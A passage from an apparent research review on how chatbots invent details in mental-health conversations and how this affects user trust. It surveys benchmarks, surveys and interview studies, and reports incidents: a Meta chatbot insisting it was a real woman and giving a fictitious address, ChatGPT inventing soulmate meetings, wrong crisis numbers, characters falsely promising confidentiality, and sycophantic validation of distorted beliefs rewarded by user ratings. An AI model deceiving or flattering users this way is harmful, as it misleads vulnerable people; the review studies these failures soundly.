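Replies about medication had the most hallucinations, while replies to crisis messages had fewer than average. This is probably because answering a medication question requires factual claims, which can be wrong, while a reply to someone who is suicidal can consist entirely of sympathy. But more than a third of the crisis replies left out something important, which could be as basic as where to call for help. Counting only hallucinations would make Llama's crisis replies look safer than its replies about medication. Ni and colleagues add that users are less likely to notice an omission, because the reply still reads as coherent and kind.

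The difference in omissions is much better established than the difference in hallucinations. Omissions occurred in 59 of 163 replies to crisis messages (36%), compared with 11% of replies on the other topics, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Hallucinations occurred in only 19 medication replies and 7 crisis replies. With samples of this size, the true rates could plausibly be from 7% to 16% for medication and from 2% to 9% for crises.

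### Longer and more complex accounts

Ni and colleagues compared messages in pairs to find out what made a message risky. Each message had four features, including the user's background, the topic and the tone. The researchers used three of these features to estimate each message's chance of leading to a failure. They then matched each message that had led to a failure with one that had a similar estimated chance but had not, and checked whether the two differed in the fourth feature.

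Only the situation made a consistent difference. In 76 pairs for hallucinations, the failed messages averaged 21.9 words and a U.S. grade 12.7 reading level, compared with 17.1 words and grade 10.1 for the others. In 135 pairs for omissions, the failed messages averaged 21.6 words, compared with 12.9 for the others. The messages with omissions also had more subordinate clauses, medical terms and pronouns with unclear referents.

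The user's background, the topic and the tone made no significant difference in these matched pairs. The abstract lists tone as one of the two most consistent factors, but that claim is based on a separate statistical model, in which tones such as "hopeless" helped to predict omissions. The lack of a topic effect is also surprising, given how many replies to crisis messages had omissions. Crisis messages probably share a desperate tone and many words about risk, so matching on tone and situation may have removed most of the difference between topics. The matching also excluded nearly half of the hallucinations and about half of the omissions, which makes smaller effects hard to detect.

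"Longer" here means about five to nine extra words. Someone describing a real divorce might write several hundred, and these results don't show how often Llama would fail on a message of that length. They also don't prove that length causes failures, since people with complicated problems write longer sentences about them. An experiment could settle this by adding harmless detail to the same message and counting the errors again.

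Ni and colleagues also paired messages that led to failures with nearly identical ones that had gone well, and used GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 3, how much each of six possible triggers distinguished the two. Ambiguity scored highest for both hallucinations and omissions. Missing clinical details scored higher for hallucinations than for omissions (2.65 against 2.26), while emotional intensity scored higher for omissions (2.46 against 2.00). One failed question, "How long does depression last?", has only five words, so length can't be the whole explanation. The answer depends on who is depressed and whether the user means one episode or a lifetime. A reply without a clarifying question has to assume one interpretation.

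These ratings are only suggestive. When two people rated a sample of the same pairs, they came within one point of each other 78% of the time, compared with the 62.5% expected if both had chosen at random on the four-point scale.

### Two tests, two meanings of hallucination

The 6.5% and the rates of 11% to 71% in *TEA-Bench* don't show that chatbots are more reliable about illness than about a user's surroundings, because the same reply can pass one test and fail the other. The table applies both sets of rules to four possible replies to an American user who writes that they want to die, assuming for *TEA-Bench* that the model has no tools.

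| Reply | Test of clinical facts | *TEA-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. That sounds unbearable." | Omission | No fault |
| "You can call or text 988 right now." | No fault | Hallucination |
| "The Harbour Street crisis centre is open tonight." (It doesn't exist.) | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "Your husband would want you to stay safe." | Omission | Probably no fault |

In the United States, 988 is the number for the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. A chatbot that gives this number follows good practice under the first set of rules but states an unsupported fact under the second. An invented husband isn't a clinical claim, so both tests may miss it, as *TEA-Bench* may too.

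*TEA-Bench* also divides by only the replies that state facts, while Ni and colleagues divide by all replies. One test runs whole conversations with a hidden time and place, and the other sends single messages. None of the nine models in *TEA-Bench* was a Llama, and a language model did the flagging. A fair comparison would score the same replies under both sets of rules. *CARE-MH* (2026) takes this approach with three other mental-health tests, scoring answers from one with the measures of another.

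### Assumptions that experts noticed

One of those three tests comes closer to measuring invented details, because its experts looked for unsupported assumptions about the user. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer anonymous posts. For each question, it collected answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus the top-voted answer by a therapist. One hundred mental-health professionals rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them, and each answer received five ratings.

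The models scored higher than the therapists on factual consistency, averaging between 3.52 and 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.92 for the therapists. Llama 3.3 came first for overall quality, with 4.29 out of 5 against 2.60 for the therapists. But the therapists' answers were informal forum posts written before 2022, so the comparison doesn't show how the therapists would do in a session with a client.

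Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the low-rated answers by type of problem. Of Llama's low-rated answers, 66.7% overgeneralised or made judgments and assumptions without enough context. Llama was the best-rated model, so it presumably had few such answers. Its second most common problem accounted for 27.8%, and the two percentages would fit a total of just 18 low-rated answers. Llama's most common problem was also the therapists' most common, appearing in 46.7% of their low-rated answers.

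For a second test, ten of the professionals wrote questions designed to provoke six specific failures, including answers based on unsupported assumptions. There were 20 questions for each failure. Five other practitioners judged nine models' answers.

| Model | Unsupported assumptions (%) | Speculation about symptoms (%) | Specific medication (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15 | 60 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
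| Llama 3.3 | 25 | 45 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 45 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 26 | 0 |

GPT-5, the newest model in the group, made the fewest unsupported assumptions. It made them in three of the 20 answers tested for this failure, compared with eight for the worst models, a gap that could easily be chance. It also speculated most about symptoms and recommended specific drugs far more readily than the other models. Because the professionals wrote the questions to provoke failures, the figures are weak evidence of how often these models make unsupported assumptions in ordinary use. Still, trained readers who looked for such assumptions found them in every model.

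Language models are much worse at finding these errors. Li and colleagues had nine models judge the forum answers, and the models often gave perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency. Most missed every incorrect sentence that at least two experts had flagged. On the provoking questions, the best judge reached an F1 score of 0.50. This score combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, so a judge could score 0.50 by catching half the failures and being right in half of its flags.

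Results for newer models often depend on language models as graders. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. Three language models graded the responses against criteria written by physicians. The best models were statistically tied, and the three graders ranked the 20 models almost identically. This agreement suggests that the grading is consistent, but the graders could also agree because they miss the same false statements.

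Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, relied on human readers. The study covers 137 counselling sessions, but licensed psychologists reviewed only 27 of them. To create those 27, the researchers took public transcripts of clients talking to human peer counsellors and had a language model write the counsellor's replies. In the other 110, seven peer counsellors tried out chatbots on themselves. The researchers analysed the counsellors' weekly discussions of these sessions, not what was said in them.

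The study lists 15 ethical violations but does not count how often each occurred. Several involve invented details. Chatbots built rapport by disclosing made-up details about themselves. One peer counsellor reported that a chatbot had said the counsellor's own actions contributed to their mental health problems. The psychologists also complained that chatbots imposed solutions without asking for more context. Other violations involved no invented details. For example, when a client felt that her father wished she had never been born, the chatbot called this a heavy burden to bear, which the psychologists said reinforced a harmful belief. The models in the study, which ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3 and Llama 3.2, are all out of date.

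### Crisis numbers

In *A Framework for Evaluating Appropriateness, Trustworthiness, and Safety* (2024), evaluators examined 121 factual replies from two mental-health chatbots and flagged 16 for wrong details, fabricated information or unverified therapies. The paper gives this as 5%, but 16 out of 121 is 13%. Few tests check crisis numbers, although anyone can do so in a minute. In this one, helplines were a particular weakness. When users said where they were, a chatbot offered unreliable local numbers. It described one number in Shanghai as a 24-hour helpline, but it was the general line of a mental health centre.

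Most of the flagged replies came from the baseline chatbot. The developers had forbidden the other chatbot, Psyfy, to give therapists' names and phone numbers, which may be why it made fewer such errors. But the evaluators tended to rate replies that lacked full details of where to find help as less appropriate.

Journalists at Futurism found worse errors when they posed as a suicidal customer to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Rufus often recommended a hotline but frequently gave the wrong number, sometimes one with too many or too few digits. Futurism gives examples but no error rate. PsyPost describes a RAND study in which ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988. ChatGPT did not invent that number, which was once correct, and the error suggests that the model was repeating its training data.

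Some newer chatbots give correct crisis-line numbers. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Grok 4.3 gave a simulated suicidal teenager both 988 and 741741, a real US text line, but the same reply also validated her suicidal thoughts. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) similarly reports that current systems are safer than older ones, but that adding a hotline to a reply doesn't make the rest of it safe.

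Larger tests mostly measure whether a reply refers the user to help, so a reply with a disconnected number could still pass. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek gave specific resources in 83% of its replies to high-risk messages, and Grok 3 gave them in none. For *Please Reach Out* (2026), Benson, Bhatia and colleagues sent eight models 840 short messages about symptoms of depression and anxiety. Referrals to professionals or helplines rose sharply when a message mentioned any symptom. They fell substantially when the researchers told the model to play a fictional character, using descriptions copied from Character.AI characters with more than 100 million chats each. This suggests that companion chatbots may be especially likely to leave out referrals. Nobody seems to have published a count of right and wrong crisis numbers across today's chatbots.

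### Reviews, screenshots and chat logs

Most real conversations with chatbots are private, so researchers have turned to what users publish. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, started with about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps, written between 2022 and 2024. They used keywords to narrow these to roughly 350,000 that mentioned AI features, then to 20,000 that also contained phrases such as "made up" or "makes no sense". Two researchers read 1,000 of these and confirmed 350 as reports of hallucinations.

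The researchers read 1,000 of the 20,000 reviews and found that 350 of them, or 35%, reported a hallucination. The published estimate of 1.75% is 350 divided by all 20,000, which is correct only if none of the 19,000 unread reviews reported one. The paper describes the 1,000 reviews in one place as a random sample and in another as the reviews that an algorithm had ranked highest. If the sample was random, 35% is the better estimate for all 20,000, but if it was the highest-ranked reviews, the true share is probably between 1.75% and 35%.

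Neither percentage measures how often chatbots hallucinate, because both count reviews and not replies. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = hallucinations × share that users notice × share of those that users write about

Reviews can show how many invented details users report, but not how often chatbots invent them. A thousand reports could come from a chatbot that rarely invents anything but has observant users, or from one that invents constantly but pleases people. Someone comforted by a false memory of an earlier conversation has little reason to leave a negative review. The apps reviewed also included image generators and work assistants. Of the confirmed reports, 38% concerned wrong facts, 25% nonsense or irrelevant output, and 15%, or about 50 reviews, fabricated information.

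*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed real conversations from screenshots that Replika users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Of 35,390 excerpts and posts from 10,149 people, 29.3% contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot. This figure covers six categories of harm, so it is not an error rate: false information, harassment, verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm, privacy violations and harm to the relationship.

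The excerpts are also far from a random sample, because people post screenshots of conversations that are funny, touching or upsetting. Each screenshot shows only a few exchanges, often too few to tell an invented memory from a real one. The user might explain in the accompanying post that a memory was invented, but only if they had noticed.

Complete chat logs would avoid some of these problems. *Beyond Simulations* draws on 20,000 real conversations and compares a mental-health chatbot called Ash with several GPT models. However, its safety tests use prepared prompts and score whether a reply answers a question about suicide directly or contains harmful content. Researchers have also studied the logs of users with delusions, but they chose those users because something had gone wrong. Dash and colleagues came closest to measuring an error rate among ordinary users, but they checked the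 notes ChatGPT stored about users, not its replies to them.

To find out which personal details in complete logs were false, researchers would have to show users the chatbot's replies and ask about each detail, preferably soon after the conversation.

### How reviews of the research judge the evidence

Systematic reviews confirm that researchers often mention hallucination, which is different from measuring it. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* found it mentioned in 15 of 27 studies of chatbots in mental healthcare. The review cites one study in which hallucinations made up 54.5% of harmful responses. That figure doesn't show how often chatbots hallucinate overall, because it doesn't include how many responses were harmful. Another study it cites on hallucination found errors in 36% of AI-written documentation, which is a different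 task from comforting someone.

In August 2026, Diel and colleagues reviewed a broader set of 119 articles on how chatbots might harm mental health. Of the 32 conceptual papers, 12 list hallucination as a risk, 12 list bias and nine list sycophancy. Some suggest that an emotional bond with a chatbot makes its false statements more dangerous because the user trusts it more. These papers make arguments but report no measurements of their own.

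The review also covers 29 empirical articles on using chatbots for mental-health support. Eighteen test chatbots on written cases or benchmarks, and only two study conversations between patients and chatbots. A single survey suggests that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. Diel and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how likely chatbots are to hallucinate when people ask about mental health, and how hallucinations affect users.

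## What happens to trust when users notice an invented detail?

A user who lives alone and reads "your husband is waiting" learns that part of a sympathetic reply was not based on anything they wrote. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this to reduce trust, and about half of the ChatGPT users in one survey said hallucinations had lowered their trust. But that survey was about general use, not emotional support. Interviews with people who use chatbots for support suggest that many keep using them despite errors, for reasons that may have little to do with trust.

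### Why one wrong detail could matter so much

The most useful definition of trust here comes from workplace research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. They argue that this willingness depends partly on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular area. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person accepts, which includes acting in line with one's words. A perceived lack of any of the three can undermine trust.

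An invented husband could reduce trust in the chatbot's ability, benevolence and integrity. The mistake suggests that the chatbot is bad at following what people write, and it makes the sympathy look like something any user would have received. The chatbot also presented a guess as a fact. A wrong opening time for a clinic would mainly raise doubts about ability, which Mayer and colleagues stress is specific to an area. A user who catches that mistake might still trust the chatbot's advice on how to talk to a manager. Doubts about integrity should spread further, because a source that presents guesses as facts on one subject may do so on any other.

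People who seek emotional support also want to feel understood. The psychologist Harry Reis and co-authors have studied what they call perceived partner responsiveness, the belief that another person understands, values and cares about us. Care and appreciation lose much of their worth if the other person is mistaken about our lives. If a chatbot offers kind words about a quarrel with a husband who doesn't exist, the user has evidence that those words weren't based on what the user had said.

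A little probability shows why one wrong detail might outweigh several right ones. Suppose a user is 90% sure that the chatbot's replies draw on what they wrote, and not just on what people in such situations usually say. Suppose also that a specific detail would be wrong 2% of the time if the user's belief were correct and 30% of the time if it weren't. (These figures are made up for the example.) By Bayes' rule,

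odds after = odds before × P(detail | reply draws on my words) / P(detail | reply says what usually fits)

The user starts with odds of 9 to 1. A wrong detail multiplies them by 0.02/0.30, or 1/15, which leaves the user 38% sure. A correct detail multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.70, or 1.4, so it takes about eight correct details to make up for one error.

A sceptical user has less trust to lose. Someone who was only 20% sure at the start would drop to just under 2%, a fall of 18 percentage points, while the first user's fall was more than 50. If most people already assume that chatbots guess, few of them will change their minds when they notice a guess.

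Both theories concern relationships between people. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to trust in a party that seems to act by its own will, and they offer their model as propositions for others to test. Someone who regards a chatbot as a tool never thought it was listening, so they can't feel let down in quite this way.

### Which details a user can check

Users lose trust over an invented detail only if they notice it, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others. The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

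| Kind of detail | Example | How the user could check | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's circumstances | "Your husband is waiting" | By reading it | Very easy |
| The shared history | "You were dreading today when we talked on Tuesday" | From memory, or by scrolling back | Easy at first, harder after months of messages |
| The chatbot itself | "I used to sit in my car for an hour"; "I've let one of our counsellors know" | By knowing what chatbots are, or by waiting to see what happens | Easy for human experiences, harder for promised actions |
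| Clinical facts and sources of help | "It usually passes within two weeks"; "The Harbour Street centre is open" | By asking a professional, or by telephoning | Hard for clinical claims, fairly easy for addresses and numbers |
| Other people's motives and diagnoses | "Your boss is jealous of you" | By asking the person, who may not know or may not say | Hard, often impossible |

Users notice invented details about their own lives without trying, but only when the details are false. In the earlier example of three possible homes, 38% of the replies that mentioned home would have matched the user's real situation by luck. Some users who received those replies might feel unusually well understood and trust the chatbot more than it deserves.

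Users may also fail to notice an invented claim about past conversations if it is vague. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected real chats from people who use chatbots for emotional support. One participant, called Syrl in the paper, wasn't sure whether the chatbot remembered an earlier conversation about self-fulfilling prophecies. It replied "of course I remember!" and added a general remark about such prophecies. The claim may have been true, but the quoted reply included no details of the earlier conversation that Syrl hadn't just mentioned, so Syrl had nothing to compare with memory. A more specific reply, such as one that named the day or the people involved, would have been easier to check.

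Another chat from the same study contains an invented detail about the chatbot itself. A participant called Owen had broken off contact with an abusive relative and feared that the relative would come looking. The chatbot replied that it had seen many other people in that situation and that none of their abusers had found or harassed them. A user can work out that a chatbot has not followed other people's lives, but a frightened person may not stop to think about it. Users also can't check the claim, because the people it describes don't exist.

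Claims about other people's motives are hard to check, and they may also be the ones users least want to check. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people were much worse at recognising an AI system's bias when it favoured their own views. A user who already half believes a flattering explanation of a bad day at work, such as "Your boss is jealous of you", has little reason to ask how the chatbot knows.

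Invented details are easier to miss in long replies. In the 75 chats that Volpato and colleagues analysed, the chatbots' messages averaged 266 words and the users' messages 38, and some participants found the long replies overwhelming.

If this ranking is roughly right, users' trust is a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy. A developer who removed only the invented husbands would probably make the chatbot more trusted, but its statements about burnout would be no more reliable.

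### A penalty built into the test

Sui and colleagues state in *TEA-Bench* that advice without a factual basis undermines users' trust and cite two papers in support, but neither measured the effect of factual errors on trust.

The first is *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, which compared human supporters' messages with a model's. Its most relevant finding is that acknowledgements such as "I see" made up 12.9% of the human supporters' messages and about 1% of the model's. This fits the idea that chatbots do less than people to show that they have followed what someone wrote. However, nobody replied to the model's messages, so the comparison can't show how they affected anyone, including whether anybody felt less understood.

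The second paper, *Social support timing and persistence in nascent entrepreneurship* (Klyver, Honig and Steffens, 2018), is about when support helps people starting businesses to persist. Emotional support mattered most early in the development of the business, and instrumental support mattered most to people who started at a younger stage of life. The study's outcome was persistence, not trust, and it was not about chatbots.

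*TEA-Bench* may help fill this gap, though its users are simulated. Its effectiveness score reflects whether the simulated user accepts the chatbot's suggestions and acts on them. Without tools, the three models with the fewest ungrounded replies scored 81 or 82 out of 100 for effectiveness, while the three with the most scored between 60 and 69. Across all nine models, the correlation between the share of ungrounded replies and effectiveness is about −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

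Much of this relationship could come from the instructions. A warning from the detector prompts the simulated user to express doubt, and another language model then scores the conversation. That model is told to treat the user's reactions as the strongest evidence of quality and to give lower marks when the user questions a suggestion, even if the advice seems reasonable. The instructions therefore tend to lower the score of a conversation that contains an ungrounded fact.

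Checking the automatic ratings against human ones doesn't remove this problem. Sui and colleagues had people score 150 of the conversations, and the human ratings of effectiveness agreed moderately well with the automatic ones. But the raters followed the same scoring instructions and read the same simulated doubts, so they would have applied the same penalty.

The built-in penalty doesn't fully explain the effectiveness scores. Qwen3-Next-80B included an ungrounded fact in 42% of its replies but still scored 80, nearly as high as the most careful models. Its inventions may have raised milder doubts, or its other qualities may have made up for them. Sui and colleagues could test how much the warning matters by repeating the conversations without it, although a language model would still be playing the user.

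The simulation also misses the opposite problem, in which a detail is accurate but the user never shared it. A model with tools can look up a user's location and suggest a nearby park without mentioning the lookup. The detector treats the park as grounded, so the simulated user isn't prompted to object. A real person who never mentioned a city might find this more alarming than a suggestion for the wrong park. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't model how trust forms over longer conversations.

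### What ChatGPT users report about their own trust

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland, conducted between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 49% said hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations don't lead to a general loss of trust. That is true in the sense that few people rejected ChatGPT altogether, but just over half reported losing some trust.

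These figures don't quite measure what happens when someone notices an error. Only 68% of participants said they had come across a hallucination, while 18% said they hadn't and 14% were unsure, so some of the people whose trust was unchanged had no hallucination to react to. Others lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. One of them wrote that every answer they had ever received now made them feel insecure.

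The published percentages cover the two questions separately, so they give only a range for the share of people who lost trust among those who had come across a hallucination. If all participants answered both questions, the highest possible share is 51/68, or 75%, which assumes that everyone who lost trust had come across a hallucination. The lowest is (51 − 32)/68, or 28%, which assumes that everyone without definite experience of one also lost trust. The anonymised answers are public, so somebody could work out a more exact figure.

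The participants mostly used ChatGPT for brainstorming, improving their writing and exploring new topics. Some adjusted their trust to the task. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. A supportive reply doesn't clearly fit either case. A user might not think to check comforting words because they may seem to have no right answer, but the same reply can contain a clinic's address or a claim about an illness.

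Participants who lost trust in ChatGPT rarely stopped using it. Two reported using it less as a supporting tool, and others went back to search engines for information. One became suspicious but did not use it less.

Ryser and colleagues also asked people whether they check what ChatGPT tells them, and 38% said they always did, 51% said they did selectively and 11% said they never did. Other surveys they cite suggest less caution. In a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and the consultancy EY found that fewer than one in three users regularly checked. The 38% is probably too high, since some participants who said they always checked also accepted ChatGPT's summaries without question.

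Several people checked an answer only when it seemed strange or unclear. Someone who does this would notice an invented husband but could miss a false claim about burnout or a jealous boss, because it would seem plausible. Ryser and colleagues also cite experimental research in which people trusted answers that came with references, even fabricated ones. Trust typically fell when people checked the references and found they were wrong. This supports the view that discovering an error is what damages trust, although a false reference is much less personal than a false detail about one's marriage.

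### People who rely on chatbots for support

Volpato and colleagues studied 24 adults who used general-purpose or companion chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, answering questions about trust after each conversation, and were then interviewed. Accurate understanding of what they had shared was crucial to their trust, and thirteen worried about replies that misread their situation or misled them. The theory of feeling understood would predict this, but worries about being misread don't show how users react to an invented detail.

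Other findings suggest that an error might do limited damage to trust. Of the 24 people interviewed, 21 said they controlled the conversation, and most of them judged for themselves whether a reply was valid. One participant, Xiam, neither fully trusted nor distrusted the chatbot and treated its replies as "a really valuable data point". Users like Xiam resemble the sceptic in the probability example, who has little trust to lose.

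Some users may also blame themselves for an invented detail. Seventeen participants had learned to shape the chatbot's replies by giving it more context or better instructions. Xiam wrote in one diary entry about feeling "unseen" by the replies, then changed the instructions and felt more seen in the next entry. The diary doesn't mention an invented detail, but users might respond to one in the same way. A user who thinks "I should have explained that I live alone" is blaming their own message instead of the chatbot. When the interviewer asked who was responsible for bad outcomes, many participants pointed to the user. Volpato and colleagues caution that most of them seemed to be thinking of users in general and might answer differently about harm to themselves.

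The interviews also suggest that people can feel heard by a chatbot without believing that it is listening. Syrl said that the chatbot doesn't understand on "a semantic or an emotional level" and found this "a bit difficult to face", but also described coming to see it as something like a best friend. If so, a wrong detail might briefly interrupt the feeling of being understood without changing what the person believes about the chatbot. A diary entry written within the hour might record that interruption, which a survey about trust could miss.

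The effect may also depend on how distressed the user is. Volpato and colleagues cite a study of chatbot support for social anxiety in which people with milder symptoms trusted the chatbot less because of its inaccuracy, poor long-term memory and limited grasp of personal situations. People with more severe problems came to trust it because it seemed empathetic and didn't judge them. If the same holds for invented details, they would reduce trust least among the people who most need accurate help. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the study didn't introduce errors and compare how the groups reacted.

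People may keep using a chatbot they don't trust. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Many knew about risks such as dependency, flattery and loss of privacy but carried on because therapy was too expensive or because they didn't want to burden their friends. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. In their theory, Mayer and colleagues also say that people may cooperate with someone they don't trust because they have no alternative. If users return after an invented detail, a company therefore can't tell whether they have forgiven the chatbot or have nobody else to talk to.

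Another problem with both interview studies is that they recruited people who were already regular users. Suppose 100 people notice an invented detail and 40 of them never open the chatbot again. Researchers who recruit current users can interview only the other 60, who will say that such mistakes are tolerable. To reach the 40, they would have to recruit people who have stopped using the chatbot.

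### Corrections, apologies and lost memories

A user who notices a mistake can point it out, and the chatbot may apologise. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the apology could help restore trust in the chatbot's integrity, because it admits the error. It does little to restore confidence in the chatbot's ability, which depends on whether later replies get the facts right. Their accuracy depends partly on the memory system, and such systems often miss changes that users report. If the system misses the correction, the chatbot could mention the husband again the next week. This second mistake would probably damage trust more than the first, because the chatbot's behaviour would contradict its apology.

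An apology can itself contain an invented detail, as when the warm Mistral-Small apologised for a mix-up that had never happened. A user who received that reply might wonder what else the chatbot had made up.

A chatbot's invented details are only partly comparable to human memory errors, although one of Ryser and colleagues' participants excused ChatGPT because it "can make mistakes like a human". A friend who says "your brother" when the user had said "your sister" has remembered most of the story, so the mistake is still a sign that they were listening. An invented husband isn't based on anything the user said. Users might more easily forgive a memory system that confuses a user's sister with her friend, because it has altered a detail they did provide.

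A fair comparison of people and chatbots would need both to make the same mistake. Researchers could ask volunteers to describe an everyday worry and then send each of them a supportive reply. They would randomly assign whether the reply contained a false detail about the volunteer's life, a true one of the same length or none, and whether the volunteer was led to believe that a person or a chatbot wrote it. Without the true detail, researchers could not tell whether volunteers reacted badly because the detail was false or because the reply seemed overfamiliar. Volunteers could rate their trust and how well understood they felt right after the reply, after a correction and again a week later.

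Companion chatbots may be a special case, because the shared history is much of what the user values. One man in Vecchione and colleagues' study had spent months building a romantic companion on ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he described the companion as "lobotomized". He tried to move her to another service but recovered "a xerox of a Xerox". The loss distressed him even though he had known all along that she wasn't real.

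This is one man's account, and his companion had lost their shared history rather than invented part of it. But it suggests that errors in a shared history can hurt even people who know they are talking to a program. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most to trust at the start of a relationship and that benevolence matters more as it develops. If this applies to chatbots, an invented detail in a first conversation would mainly make the chatbot seem careless with the truth, while the same detail after six months would seem more like a sign that it doesn't care about the user.

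## What happens when users believe an invented detail?

A user who believes an invented detail may act on it. Some people have travelled to meet partners who existed only in a chatbot's replies. Nobody knows how common such cases are. In studies of real conversations, chatbots seem to mislead users mostly by agreeing with their existing beliefs and less often by making things up, although the two are often hard to separate.

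### Appointments with people who did not exist

In the spring of 2025 Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, was using ChatGPT to work on scripts when its replies turned to her past lives. NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that the chatbot told her she had known her soulmate in 87 earlier lives and that the two would meet on 27 April at a nature preserve on the coast. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* gives the soulmate's name as Aven, supposedly another writer in Los Angeles.

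Small visited the meeting place beforehand and couldn't find the bench ChatGPT had described. ChatGPT then moved the meeting to a beach a mile away, where she waited until after sunset, but nobody came. It apologised for leading her to expect a real event, but soon returned to its earlier persona and said the soulmate wasn't ready. It later named a Los Angeles bookstore and a new time, 3:14 p.m. on 24 May. She went, waited again and stopped believing it.

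Small inspected the location and says she repeatedly asked the chatbot whether its claims were real, as a careful user should. But whenever a claim proved false, the chatbot invented something else to explain why.

NPR quotes messages about both meetings from transcripts that Small shared. By her own account, she never prompted any role play. She already believed in past lives, so the chatbot may have built on that belief, but it supplied the dates and places. OpenAI told NPR that a newer model was better at recognising delusion and distress. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o, the model Small had used.

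A second case ended in a death. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes romantic Facebook Messenger chats between Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and injured his head and neck. He died after three days on life support. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that the address was fictitious and that he left despite his daughter's pleas to stay at home. Meta declined to comment on the circumstances.

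The chatbot's messages led him to set out that night to meet a woman who didn't exist. He could have fallen on any journey, though, so the messages don't explain his fall as directly. Whether Meta is responsible for his death is a separate legal and moral question.

### What the other person is thinking

An invented account of somebody's motives can do harm even if it doesn't send the user anywhere. The best evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations and summarise them in groups.

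One model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the risk that each remaining conversation would distort the user's beliefs as none, mild, moderate or severe. It rated the risk as severe in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. It also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048%, or about one in 2,100.

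Rates this low are difficult to measure. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. But it would also have missed many adopted beliefs, because it could detect one only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues consider their figure for adopted beliefs a lower bound, which is reasonable only if false alarms were rare.

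The severe category covers both replies that confirm a delusion and replies that contain fabricated information. To separate them, the researchers took 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe and grouped them by how the distortion arose. The most common mechanism was validation of what the user already believed, followed by false precision, in which the chatbot gives specific answers to questions that nobody could answer. Claims such as "he is clearly a narcissist" were less common, and outright fabrication was rare.

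Invented details may still have been common, because the study counts some of them as diagnostic claims or false precision. A chatbot that has heard only one side of the story invents a detail when it diagnoses an absent partner or gives a precise estimate of how likely he is to come back. It can also invent details while agreeing with a user, as when it sides with a woman who suspects her partner of lying and then adds that he is hiding a second phone.

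Other people's mental states were the most common subject of these distortions and are the hardest for users to check. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe false accounts, including claims about a romantic interest's hidden feelings. Some sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. The classifier had access only to the conversation, so it couldn't establish what a partner really felt. For such claims, it detected unjustified confidence, and some of the chatbot's guesses may have been right.

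In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could therefore reward responses that risk distorting users' beliefs.

### Promises that nobody can keep

Some invented details are about the help itself, such as whether it is confidential. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026), of the American consumer organisations U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, report on tests of five popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. When the test user asked about privacy, all five characters claimed that the conversation was confidential, and one promised that it would stay "just between you and me". But Character.AI's terms allow the company to share user data with third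 parties.

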